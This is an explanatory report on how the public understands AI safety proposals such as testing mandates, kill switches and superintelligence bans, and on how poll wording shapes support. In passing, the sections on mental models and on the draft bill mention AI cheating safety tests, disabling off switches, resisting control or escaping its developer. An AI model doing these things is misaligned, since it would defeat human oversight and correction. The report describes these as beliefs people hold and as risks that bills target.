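# How the public understands AI safety measures and why misunderstood proposals draw opposition

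## What is an AI safety measure, and what does it take to understand one?

An AI safety measure is a rule, practice or agreement that aims to reduce harm from AI systems. Some are laws that bind companies and some are voluntary commitments. Most of the measures now in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which usually cost a great deal to train. The United States Congress has done little to restrain the industry, but there are many proposals for the session that opens in January 2027. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the leading ones include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Some lawmakers also want a "kill switch", and one senator wants a permanent ban on the most advanced AI.

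Few people will read any of these bills. Most will see a headline, a poll question or an opponent's summary, and judge the proposal they think it describes. In a poll, opposition from someone who understands a bill looks the same as opposition from someone who has mistaken it for a different bill.

### The main kinds of measure

Testing before release requires a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it, and a government agency sometimes does part of the testing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with a serious cyberattack or a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, according to MeriTalk's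 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation does the checking instead. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Licensing goes further than a plain testing duty, because the developer may not release a model until an agency approves it. Under a testing duty, the developer tests the model, reports the results, and may then release it unless somebody intervenes. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill falls between the two. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline, so calling the bill a licensing scheme is a slight exaggeration. It is wrong to describe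 President Trump's executive order of June 2026 that way, since MeriTalk reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order's text expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing.

Thresholds determine who has to comply. They are set in computing power or money, which stand in for danger because regulators can measure them more easily than risk. One House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, and a new cabinet secretary would adjust that figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

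Under a shutdown requirement, a developer must be able to switch off a model it controls. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. People can easily favour the requirement but dislike giving the government that power. Checks on AI chips apply instead to the companies that make, sell or house the specialised hardware on which frontier models run. These companies might need a licence to sell or export the chips, or have to build in hardware attestation, a way to verify what a chip is and how its owner has configured it.

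### Pause, slowdown and ban

A pause is a temporary halt to some defined part of AI development. A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower rate. A ban has no planned end. The most prominent proposed ban concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task.

Even people who draft AI legislation or poll on it blur the distinctions between bans, pauses and licensing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines all three. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, and then require federal approval before advanced systems could be deployed. Yet Sanders summed up the bill as "slow it down", as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.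 The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation, made the opposite mistake in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It reports on voters' appetite for "an outright ban", but the option respondents saw was a pause that would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe.

To understand a pause proposal, a reader needs to know which activities would stop, who would have to stop them, and what would end the pause. The Sanders–Casar bill specifies all three. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the bill's computing threshold during the pause, or deploy one not yet on the market. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director told the Associated Press that the time gained would let Congress write good legislation, which explains the purpose of the pause but not how to tell when that purpose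 has been met.

Accounts of the bill also define superintelligence differently. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti and The Standard both describe a ban on systems that surpass it. Crowell & Moring list narrower criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems, which sound much closer to what frontier models already do. Even a careful reader of one account could therefore misjudge whether the ban would cover only hypothetical future systems or some much closer to today's.

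### Five levels of understanding

A person may only have heard of a measure, or may also know whom it covers, what it requires, how it would reduce harm, and what it would cost. One example of a measure is a draft federal bill that would require safety testing from the largest developers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has shared the draft with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts sets out its terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

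The first level is having heard of the bill, and most people will not reach it because the text is an early, private draft. Awareness can be low even for official, public policy. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), research for an Australian campaign on safe AI, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. Once the researchers had told them the basics, most thought the two could be effective, so people can form an opinion about a measure while knowing little about it.

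The second level is knowing whom a measure covers. The framework behind Anthropic's draft applies only to developers that train very large models and either have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It does not cover a ten-person firm that builds an app on somebody else's model.

At the third level, a person knows the duties. A covered developer would have to test its models for serious risks, publish its safety plans and reports about new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Department of Commerce about any major safety incident. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds. The department could seek to block a model only to prevent foreseeable and imminent harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than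 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The bill does not create a licensing system, so a person who thinks officials would approve each release has misunderstood it.

The fourth level is the mechanism. Testing is meant to reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still controls the model. An outside evaluator, who has less incentive to overlook problems, checks the developer's work, and in a grave case a court stops the model before it does damage. Any of these steps can fail. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government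 reviews. A person can therefore understand how the measure is supposed to work and still doubt that it would.

The bill's drawbacks are the hardest part of it to determine. Covered developers would pay for tests, evaluators and reports, and might release models later than they wanted. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would disappoint people who prefer the state rules but help companies that have to follow several sets of them. Firms that only buy AI tools would probably be affected too, since Baker Botts expects testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts.

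An observer can check beliefs at the second and third levels against the text of the bill and mark them right or wrong. At the fourth and fifth levels, the answer depends partly on the design and partly on a forecast. An observer who marks a forecast as an error only because the bill's backers would not share it wrongly counts an opponent as someone who does not understand the bill.

### Uninformed, misinformed or opposed

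Someone who has no idea whether Anthropic's draft covers small firms is uninformed, but someone who is sure that it does is misinformed. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) drew this distinction in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* and criticized political scientists for lumping the two together.

Their evidence came from a telephone survey of Illinois residents about welfare policy. They gave one random group of about 300 people a multiple-choice quiz on six facts, such as the size of the average payment and welfare's share of the federal budget, and asked after each answer how confident the person was. Depending on the question, between two-thirds and 90% answered wrongly, and only 3% got more than half of the six right. Yet on every question a majority felt very or fairly confident. On most questions, the people furthest from the truth were the most confident.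 For example, among people who correctly estimated that 7% of families were on welfare, 47% were confident, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. All these percentages exclude "don't know" answers, and some of the people who did answer were no doubt guessing. The confidence question helps to distinguish guesses from firm beliefs, though imperfectly.

The difference matters partly because random guesses tend to cancel out across a population, whereas an error that many people share pushes the total in one direction. Most of the errors in Illinois made welfare look larger or more generous than it was. Misinformed people may also be harder to teach. When interviewers read the correct facts to another group, its policy preferences did not differ from those of people who had heard nothing. In a follow-up, 66 students gave their own estimate of welfare spending and their preferred level, and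 some were then immediately told the true figure. Among those students, the mistaken estimates no longer predicted their views, though the sample was too small for this to be more than a hint. Kuklinski and colleagues also could not establish how far beliefs drive preferences and how far people pick beliefs to suit the preferences they already have. The same problem applies to any attempt to blame opposition on false beliefs.

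Disagreement is the opposition or support that would remain if the person described the measure correctly. A critic can understand a bill and still object to it. For example, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out the argument that rules on models do little to prevent harm, because so much depends on how people use the models, and that these rules burden useful applications, scientific work and competition.

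Misrepresentation, finally, is a false public description of a measure, whether or not the speaker knows it is false. Listeners become misinformed only if they believe it. In *It Isn't What We Don't Know that Gives Us Trouble*, a study of American opinion on climate change, Hochschild and Einstein (2014) argue that politicians have partisan reasons to keep misinformed people politically active.

The complaint "this will hurt startups", which was also made about California's SB 1047, can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a founder says it about Anthropic's draft because she believes her ten-person company would have to test models and file reports. She has misread the scope. Now suppose another founder knows the thresholds but builds on a large developer's model, and expects that developer to delay releases, raise prices and add compliance terms to its contracts. He may be wrong,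 but he is forecasting indirect effects, which the text of the bill can't refute. (A third case is harder to classify, because a very well-funded young company that trains huge models and spends over $1 billion a year on research would be covered, and some people would still call it a startup.) Asking whether they support the bill would not distinguish the first founder from the second, but asking which companies would have to run the tests would.

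### Mistaken support, and why it matters

The deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology or policy mainly because they lack knowledge of it, leaves out the mistakes that supporters make. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, who came from online opt-in panels, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not specify a mechanism, and the institute lists three different layers of control that the phrase could cover: limits on access to chips, action on the running model (such as cutting off users' access), and control over the power and networks of data centres. It adds that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. People can agree that such a switch should exist without being mistaken, but they would be wrong to believe that engineers already know how to guarantee one, or that a duty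 on a developer covers copies of a model running on machines the developer does not control. The 86% figure does not show how many people hold either belief.

Someone can similarly support the Sanders–Casar bill without fully understanding it. A supporter who thinks it forbids only some future superhuman machine has missed the pause, which would stop companies from training or even fine-tuning any system above the threshold. Learning this might or might not change their support.

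Such errors matter because public opinion affects which measures pass. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on audits, but legislators will read the result as pressure to act. Kuklinski and colleagues point out that policy often depends on the margins of collective opinion, so small shifts can be enough.

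Public understanding also matters after a law passes. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that some of the ways a society adapts to AI risks work only if the public is aware of them, understands them and supports them. People who support a measure because they misunderstand it may withdraw their support once it takes effect and they find out what it requires.

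## What do polls show about knowledge and support, and how much depends on the question?

By late 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast and that they wanted more rules for it. Pollsters rarely checked whether respondents knew what any particular rule would require. Support for much the same measure also varied a great deal depending on how the question was asked, by more than 40 points in one survey.

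### American opinion in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, from a panel whose members NORC recruits at random instead of accepting volunteers. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Most of the others were content with the pace. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These are views about AI and the government's priorities, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast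 may still dislike every bill that would slow it.

Quinnipiac University asked about remedies in the same week, in a survey of 1,202 adults with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for the pace of work, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Arabic-language El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% chose the current pace and 5% a faster one.

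Press reports can blur such answers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans favour "slowing or stopping AI development altogether". That figure combines two different answers. The word "altogether" is also wrong for the people who chose to stop, because their option applied only to powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate them.

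Very few people want to stop AI completely, and the public would rather slow it down, according to *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News' report on the survey of 2,051 adults it conducted with YouGov on September 16–18. This is hard to reconcile with an April memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which claimed that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment".

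Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many of them evidently wanted both to slow down and to stay ahead, and separate questions about each did not require them to choose. Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option sounds attractive and does not mention that the country might lose its lead by being cautious.

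Polls from October, just before the midterm elections, had similar results. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among that poll's more than 2,500 respondents, most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. In another October survey, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent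 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

Polls differ widely on how many Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the differences are not good evidence of a trend. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* cites 70% from Semafor and Gallup and only 44% from Politico. Fox News found 6 in 10 early in the year, but it asked about the use of AI, while other pollsters asked about its development. Opinion can hardly have swung by 27 points within a few months, so most of the spread must come from the questions and the samples. A review of the field by Dreksler and colleagues found a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which ask comparable samples the same question year after year.

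Agreement is also weaker on who should write the rules. Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll in which 97% wanted AI safety regulation when he urged Congress to legislate. The number appears to come from Gallup, which found in 2025 that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In the same survey, only 54% wanted the government to make rules for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set. Some of the 97% would therefore have been satisfied without a new law.

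People seem to prefer checks from outside both government and industry. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and Navigator Research found that Americans trust such experts more than any other group to regulate AI. This preference may explain part of the difference between the 86% who supported independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll and the 57% of voters in Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) who wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Demand Progress campaigns for such oversight and polled a year before Quinnipiac. Distrust of both government and industry predates these two polls. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from 2023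 in which 82% of American voters said that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and 63% of the public thought that government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough.

Party matters more for some questions than for others. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The AI Policy Institute's June survey found smaller gaps on specific safeguards. The parties were two to six points apart on its main safety questions, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing by the government (65% to 56%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise noted a "relative lack of partisan polarization" in the summer. These last two surveys came before the September argument over a slowdown, which President Trump publicly opposed, so the gap may have widened since.

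### Preferences in seven countries

Most of this polling is American, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, people agreed on average that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

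The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, rely on government or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

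A split of 56 to 44 is much narrower than Quinnipiac's result, in which 81% said safety should come before innovation. Some of the difference comes from the countries sampled. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The method matters too, because the bill's other two features, who would enforce it and how, also influenced each choice. A bare question about safety and innovation gives people nothing else to weigh.

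Countries differed on the other two features, which the pooled results don't show. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Americans were indifferent between the two, although 55% had supported coordination with allies when an AI Policy Institute question asked only about that.

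Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy, above all in the United States, is out of line with what citizens want. The evidence supports this conclusion on safety, but the proposals they tested were too general to show much about opinion on particular measures. None mentioned an audit, a computing threshold or a shutdown requirement. They invented the proposals partly to keep people from thinking of real ones. The experiment measures which aims people favour, but not whether they would recognise those aims in an actual bill.

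### What respondents know

The questions behind these results didn't test whether people knew what a measure requires. A pollster could ask which companies a bill covers, or whether officials must approve a model before its release, and then compare the views of people who answered correctly with everyone else's. Polls on AI seldom do this. Minderoo's Australian survey comes closest, but it measured only whether people had heard of a policy.

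Questions about knowledge of AI in general are more common, but they are a poor substitute because somebody can know a lot about chatbots without knowing anything about audits. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. This is consistent with the deficit model, but it could also be that people who already worry about AI read more about it. Dreksler and colleagues also complain that researchers make too little use of validated measures, which are questions that earlier work has shown to measure what they are meant to measure.

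People will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. There was no such act, yet about a third of respondents took a side. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. A pseudo-opinion is an answer made up on the spot about something the respondent has never considered. Such answers aren't necessarily random, since a person who distrusts government might guess that the act gave officials more power and say it should be repealed.

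AI polls differ from this experiment because the measures are usually real and the question describes them. The answer can be a sensible reaction to that description, but it is a mistake to report it as a verdict on the bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as "forthcoming legislation" on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The following week, before they had introduced it, the pollster Data for Progress reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal, according to Common Dreams. Hardly any of those voters can have known where the bill would set its computing threshold, or that its pause would extend to fine-tuning. They also gave one answer covering both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so the 68%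 is not a measure of how many would accept either one alone.

The answer choices can also create opinions. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,000 Californians about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to make plans for preventing catastrophes. In the results, given in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*, 38% answered "not sure" when asked whether their state legislators should vote for the bill. Respondents were also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and the published results for that question have no "not sure" row. Practically everyone picked one of the three answers, and 60% chose "just right". So about a third of the sample rated the bill's strictness without knowing whether they wanted it to pass.

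### A pause and its alternatives

Polling on a pause in AI development dates from spring 2023, when an open letter from technology leaders and researchers called for one. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question and estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.

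Rethink Priorities tried to make its question more neutral. It told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions gave a number above 1,000, and it added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that these changes may explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's versions also briefly stated the opposing case, and support was still 60%. The two organisations also recruited respondents differently, so the nine-point gap cannot be attributed entirely to wording. Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was new to most people and that pollsters still had to make sure they were not collecting pseudo-opinions.

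The way a poll describes AI may also matter, though its effects are hard to predict. Monmouth University's January 2023 poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 48% did, on a question with more answer options. Although Monmouth's description sounds more alarming, fewer of its respondents favoured a federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines: 55%, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities' survey, which used a very similar question.

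Results differ much more when pollsters change the alternative on offer. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about barring systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents easily preferred this to no regulation, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to it by three to one. A voter who likes standards best, a halt second and no regulation least could give both answers without being confused. Either figure is misleading if a campaigner quotes it alone as "support for a pause".

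| Poll | What people could support | What else they could choose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | Disagree | 82% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
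| YouGov, in Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause on some AI development | Oppose | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on some AI research | Oppose, or stay neutral | 51% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

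The 82% at the top is probably partly due to the question's format. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer gives them, and the institute presented its three most popular control measures, including the "off switch" at 86%, as statements of this kind. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, found similarly high support. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Those shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have supported both policies. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose one, more chose slowing development than stopping it.

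The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern when it asked about banning local data centres, describing the ban in identical words each time but changing the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements and other guardrails. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could have reported either a majority for the ban or a majority, or nearly one, against it.

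As the institute stresses, a majority supported federal oversight in all eight versions of its question, which is good evidence that the general preference is real. But the majority ranged from 59% when the question was about government tests for national-security risks to 78% when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. The institute's respondents were also volunteers, who may differ from other voters in ways that weighting does not correct. To check its methods, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov also uses an online panel of volunteers, so the check could miss an error that such panels share.

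### Three polls on one California bill

SB 1047 is the clearest case of pollsters describing one bill in incompatible ways. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute found 59% of Californians in favour and 20% against. A month later, Bold Decision found 28% in favour and 46% against. In September, a second poll from the institute, co-authored with a critic of the bill, found 62% in favour and 25% against. The legislature amended the bill in the meantime, but no amendment could explain support falling 31 points and then rising 34 within ten weeks. Sampling error cannot explain it either, since the largest margin of error reported for the three polls was 5.2 points.

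Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12. Its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), includes the full questions but does not identify a client. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the poll shortly before the Assembly voted, and a Chamber spokeswoman defended it, according to The American Prospect.

In the question, the pollsters told voters that the bill would set up a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would expose "small startup companies" to fines of "tens of millions of dollars" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also warned that rules like these might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. They did not mention safety, testing or any harm the bill was meant to prevent, and gave no argument from its supporters. Just before this question, voters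 had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years.

The sentence about startups was false. SB 1047 applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. The Chamber replied that the question's wording came directly from the bill's text on penalties. The bill did include penalties, but the question applied them to companies the bill did not cover. A company also would not have owed fines simply for ignoring officials. According to The American Prospect, the attorney general could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices.

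State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a "push poll question". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, and the caller has no interest in the answers, whereas Bold Decision collected and published them. Its result helps estimate how voters would react if they heard only this account of the bill and believed it. Rosenblatt's memo goes further, reporting that "almost half of voters are opposed", although many of those voters may have been opposing a law on small startups that nobody had proposed.

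The AI Policy Institute, which ran and published the July poll, exists partly to press lawmakers to regulate AI. It told voters that the bill would make companies that develop advanced AI "conduct safety tests", and would hold them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken proper precautions. It then presented arguments from both sides. The opponents' case was longer, but part of it was only an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering". The institute repeated the opponents' worry that small developers would suffer most without mentioning the $100 million threshold. That omission may have reduced support for the bill, but voters were also not told the size of the penalties or the cost of complying, which may have increased it.

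Later questions in the same survey asked about parts of the bill separately, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the results. Safety measures against hazardous capabilities had 74% support and 5% opposition. A new state division to oversee developers had only 53% support, with 34% unsure. Bold Decision therefore opened its description with one of the bill's least popular parts, and presented it as an agency that would decide how companies may develop AI. The shutdown requirement had 73% support, but respondents read that developers must be able to disable copies of a model "in their position", presumably a misprint for "possession". Many may have missed that the duty covered only a developer's own copies.

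The institute wrote the questions for the September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14. The question, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed requirements that included "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" for developers of large models, and mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. The argument it gave against the bill came from informed critics, who said the bill could concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify).

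Ball's involvement makes it hard to dismiss the 62% as the product of an advocate's wording, but the question still had faults. It referred to "large AI models" without saying how large, and the phrase "for violations" made the attorney general's power to sue sound broader than it was. In the bill's favor, the question gave the full official title, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation", and dropped the warning that companies might leave California. The supporters' case came after the opponents' this time, the reverse of July, but the order seems to have made little difference, as support was about 60% both times.

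Together, the July and September polls are better evidence than Bold Decision's poll that Californians liked SB 1047's goals. None of the three specified which companies the bill covered, so they don't show how voters would have judged it if they had been told.

### Does support fall once a campaign begins?

Support for SB 1047 rose in AI Policy Institute polls while opponents campaigned against the bill. The American Prospect reports that the institute found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% at the end of the month. Over the same weeks, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress asked him for a veto on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. The polls are rough evidence against the common view that early support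 for an unfamiliar measure can only fall once opponents start to make their case.

These figures are evidence against a simple version of the ceiling claim, but weaker evidence than they look, because the institute described the bill to respondents in each survey. People who had never heard of the bill or of Pelosi's statement could still say they supported it, and many of the 70% had probably never encountered the campaign.

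The September poll tested some of the campaign's arguments and endorsements. On the first question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When the pollsters gave fuller arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, supporters led by 54% to 28%. When they named prominent backers such as Elon Musk and critics such as Pelosi, the lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%. The questions differed in form, which may explain part of the decline. Still, this is what one would expect if informed opposition reduces support without reversing the lead.

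Much of that support was probably shallow to begin with. In the July survey, 47% said it would make no difference to their vote if their state representative had backed the bill. Bold Decision's 28% suggests how far support might drop if every voter heard a hostile, partly false description and no reply, though in a real campaign the bill's backers would reply.

National opinion has so far moved the other way. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of Americans who want more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, even though the president opposed new restraints on the industry for much of that time. But people can say they want "more regulation" without accepting any particular trade-off, and a general wish gives opponents less to attack than a bill does.

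A proper test would follow the same people through a campaign over a specific measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a panel it could use for this. It says that 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 adults it interviewed in June and July 2026 had also taken part in its survey earlier in the year. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, said when it released the summer results that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, many people who now support AI safety measures could change their minds when a politician they trust takes a side.

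## How do people form a view of a measure they have never met?

If Levendusky is right, many people will take their view of AI safety measures from politicians. But someone who hears of a shutdown requirement for the first time can also form a view on their own, because they already have some idea of what AI is and what might go wrong with it. They know roughly how governments regulate medicines and aircraft, and they have probably seen a film about a machine that rebels. They can use any of these to guess what the measure would do, often without noticing that they are guessing.

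### Mental models of AI

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to infer what a measure would do. Suppose someone pictures a chatbot as ordinary software, where faults are mistakes in the programmer's instructions and can be corrected once found. They would think a dangerous AI model was just badly written, and that its engineers could fix it after the first complaint, as they would fix a banking app. A law requiring engineers to look for dangers before release would then seem like pointless paperwork.

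People who think of a frontier model as ordinary software may reason logically, but they start from the wrong assumption that developers write its behaviour line by line. Developers instead train the model, using an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can point to the number that makes it willing to help with a weapon. Further training or filters often work against an unwanted behaviour, so it isn't absurd to think that engineers can fix things. But developers can't easily establish whether the behaviour has gone or has only become rarer in the cases they tried. Much of the argument for testing and outside audits rests on that uncertainty, which a person with ordinary software in mind has no reason to consider.

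The opposite picture, of AI as a scheming mind, also leads to mistakes. Someone who holds it may infer that AI would cheat in any test and disable any off switch, so only a permanent ban could help. That person might support a ban and dismiss audits as useless, even though auditors also check routine matters, such as whether a company follows its own safety plan.

People held a wide range of ideas about AI before ChatGPT existed. For *I Don't Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?* (Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau, 2021), students on an undergraduate course interviewed 50 people. They asked how each person would explain AI to a friend, and what they would expect of a door or a bank account with AI in it. The answers ranged from a simple automated device to an agent in full control and a "self-learning superpower". The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, since most people had never used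 a chatbot at the time, but they are still good evidence that "AI" can mean very different things to people who hear the same sentence about it.

A person's picture of AI also affects what they think a measure covers. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 3,804 consumers in which 90% knew that voice assistants used AI, but almost a third did not count social media as AI. Someone who thinks of AI as machines that talk could easily misjudge the scope of a rule on "AI systems".

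The closest evidence on how such pictures relate to views of a particular measure comes from experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that might resist control. Overall, 35% agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29.

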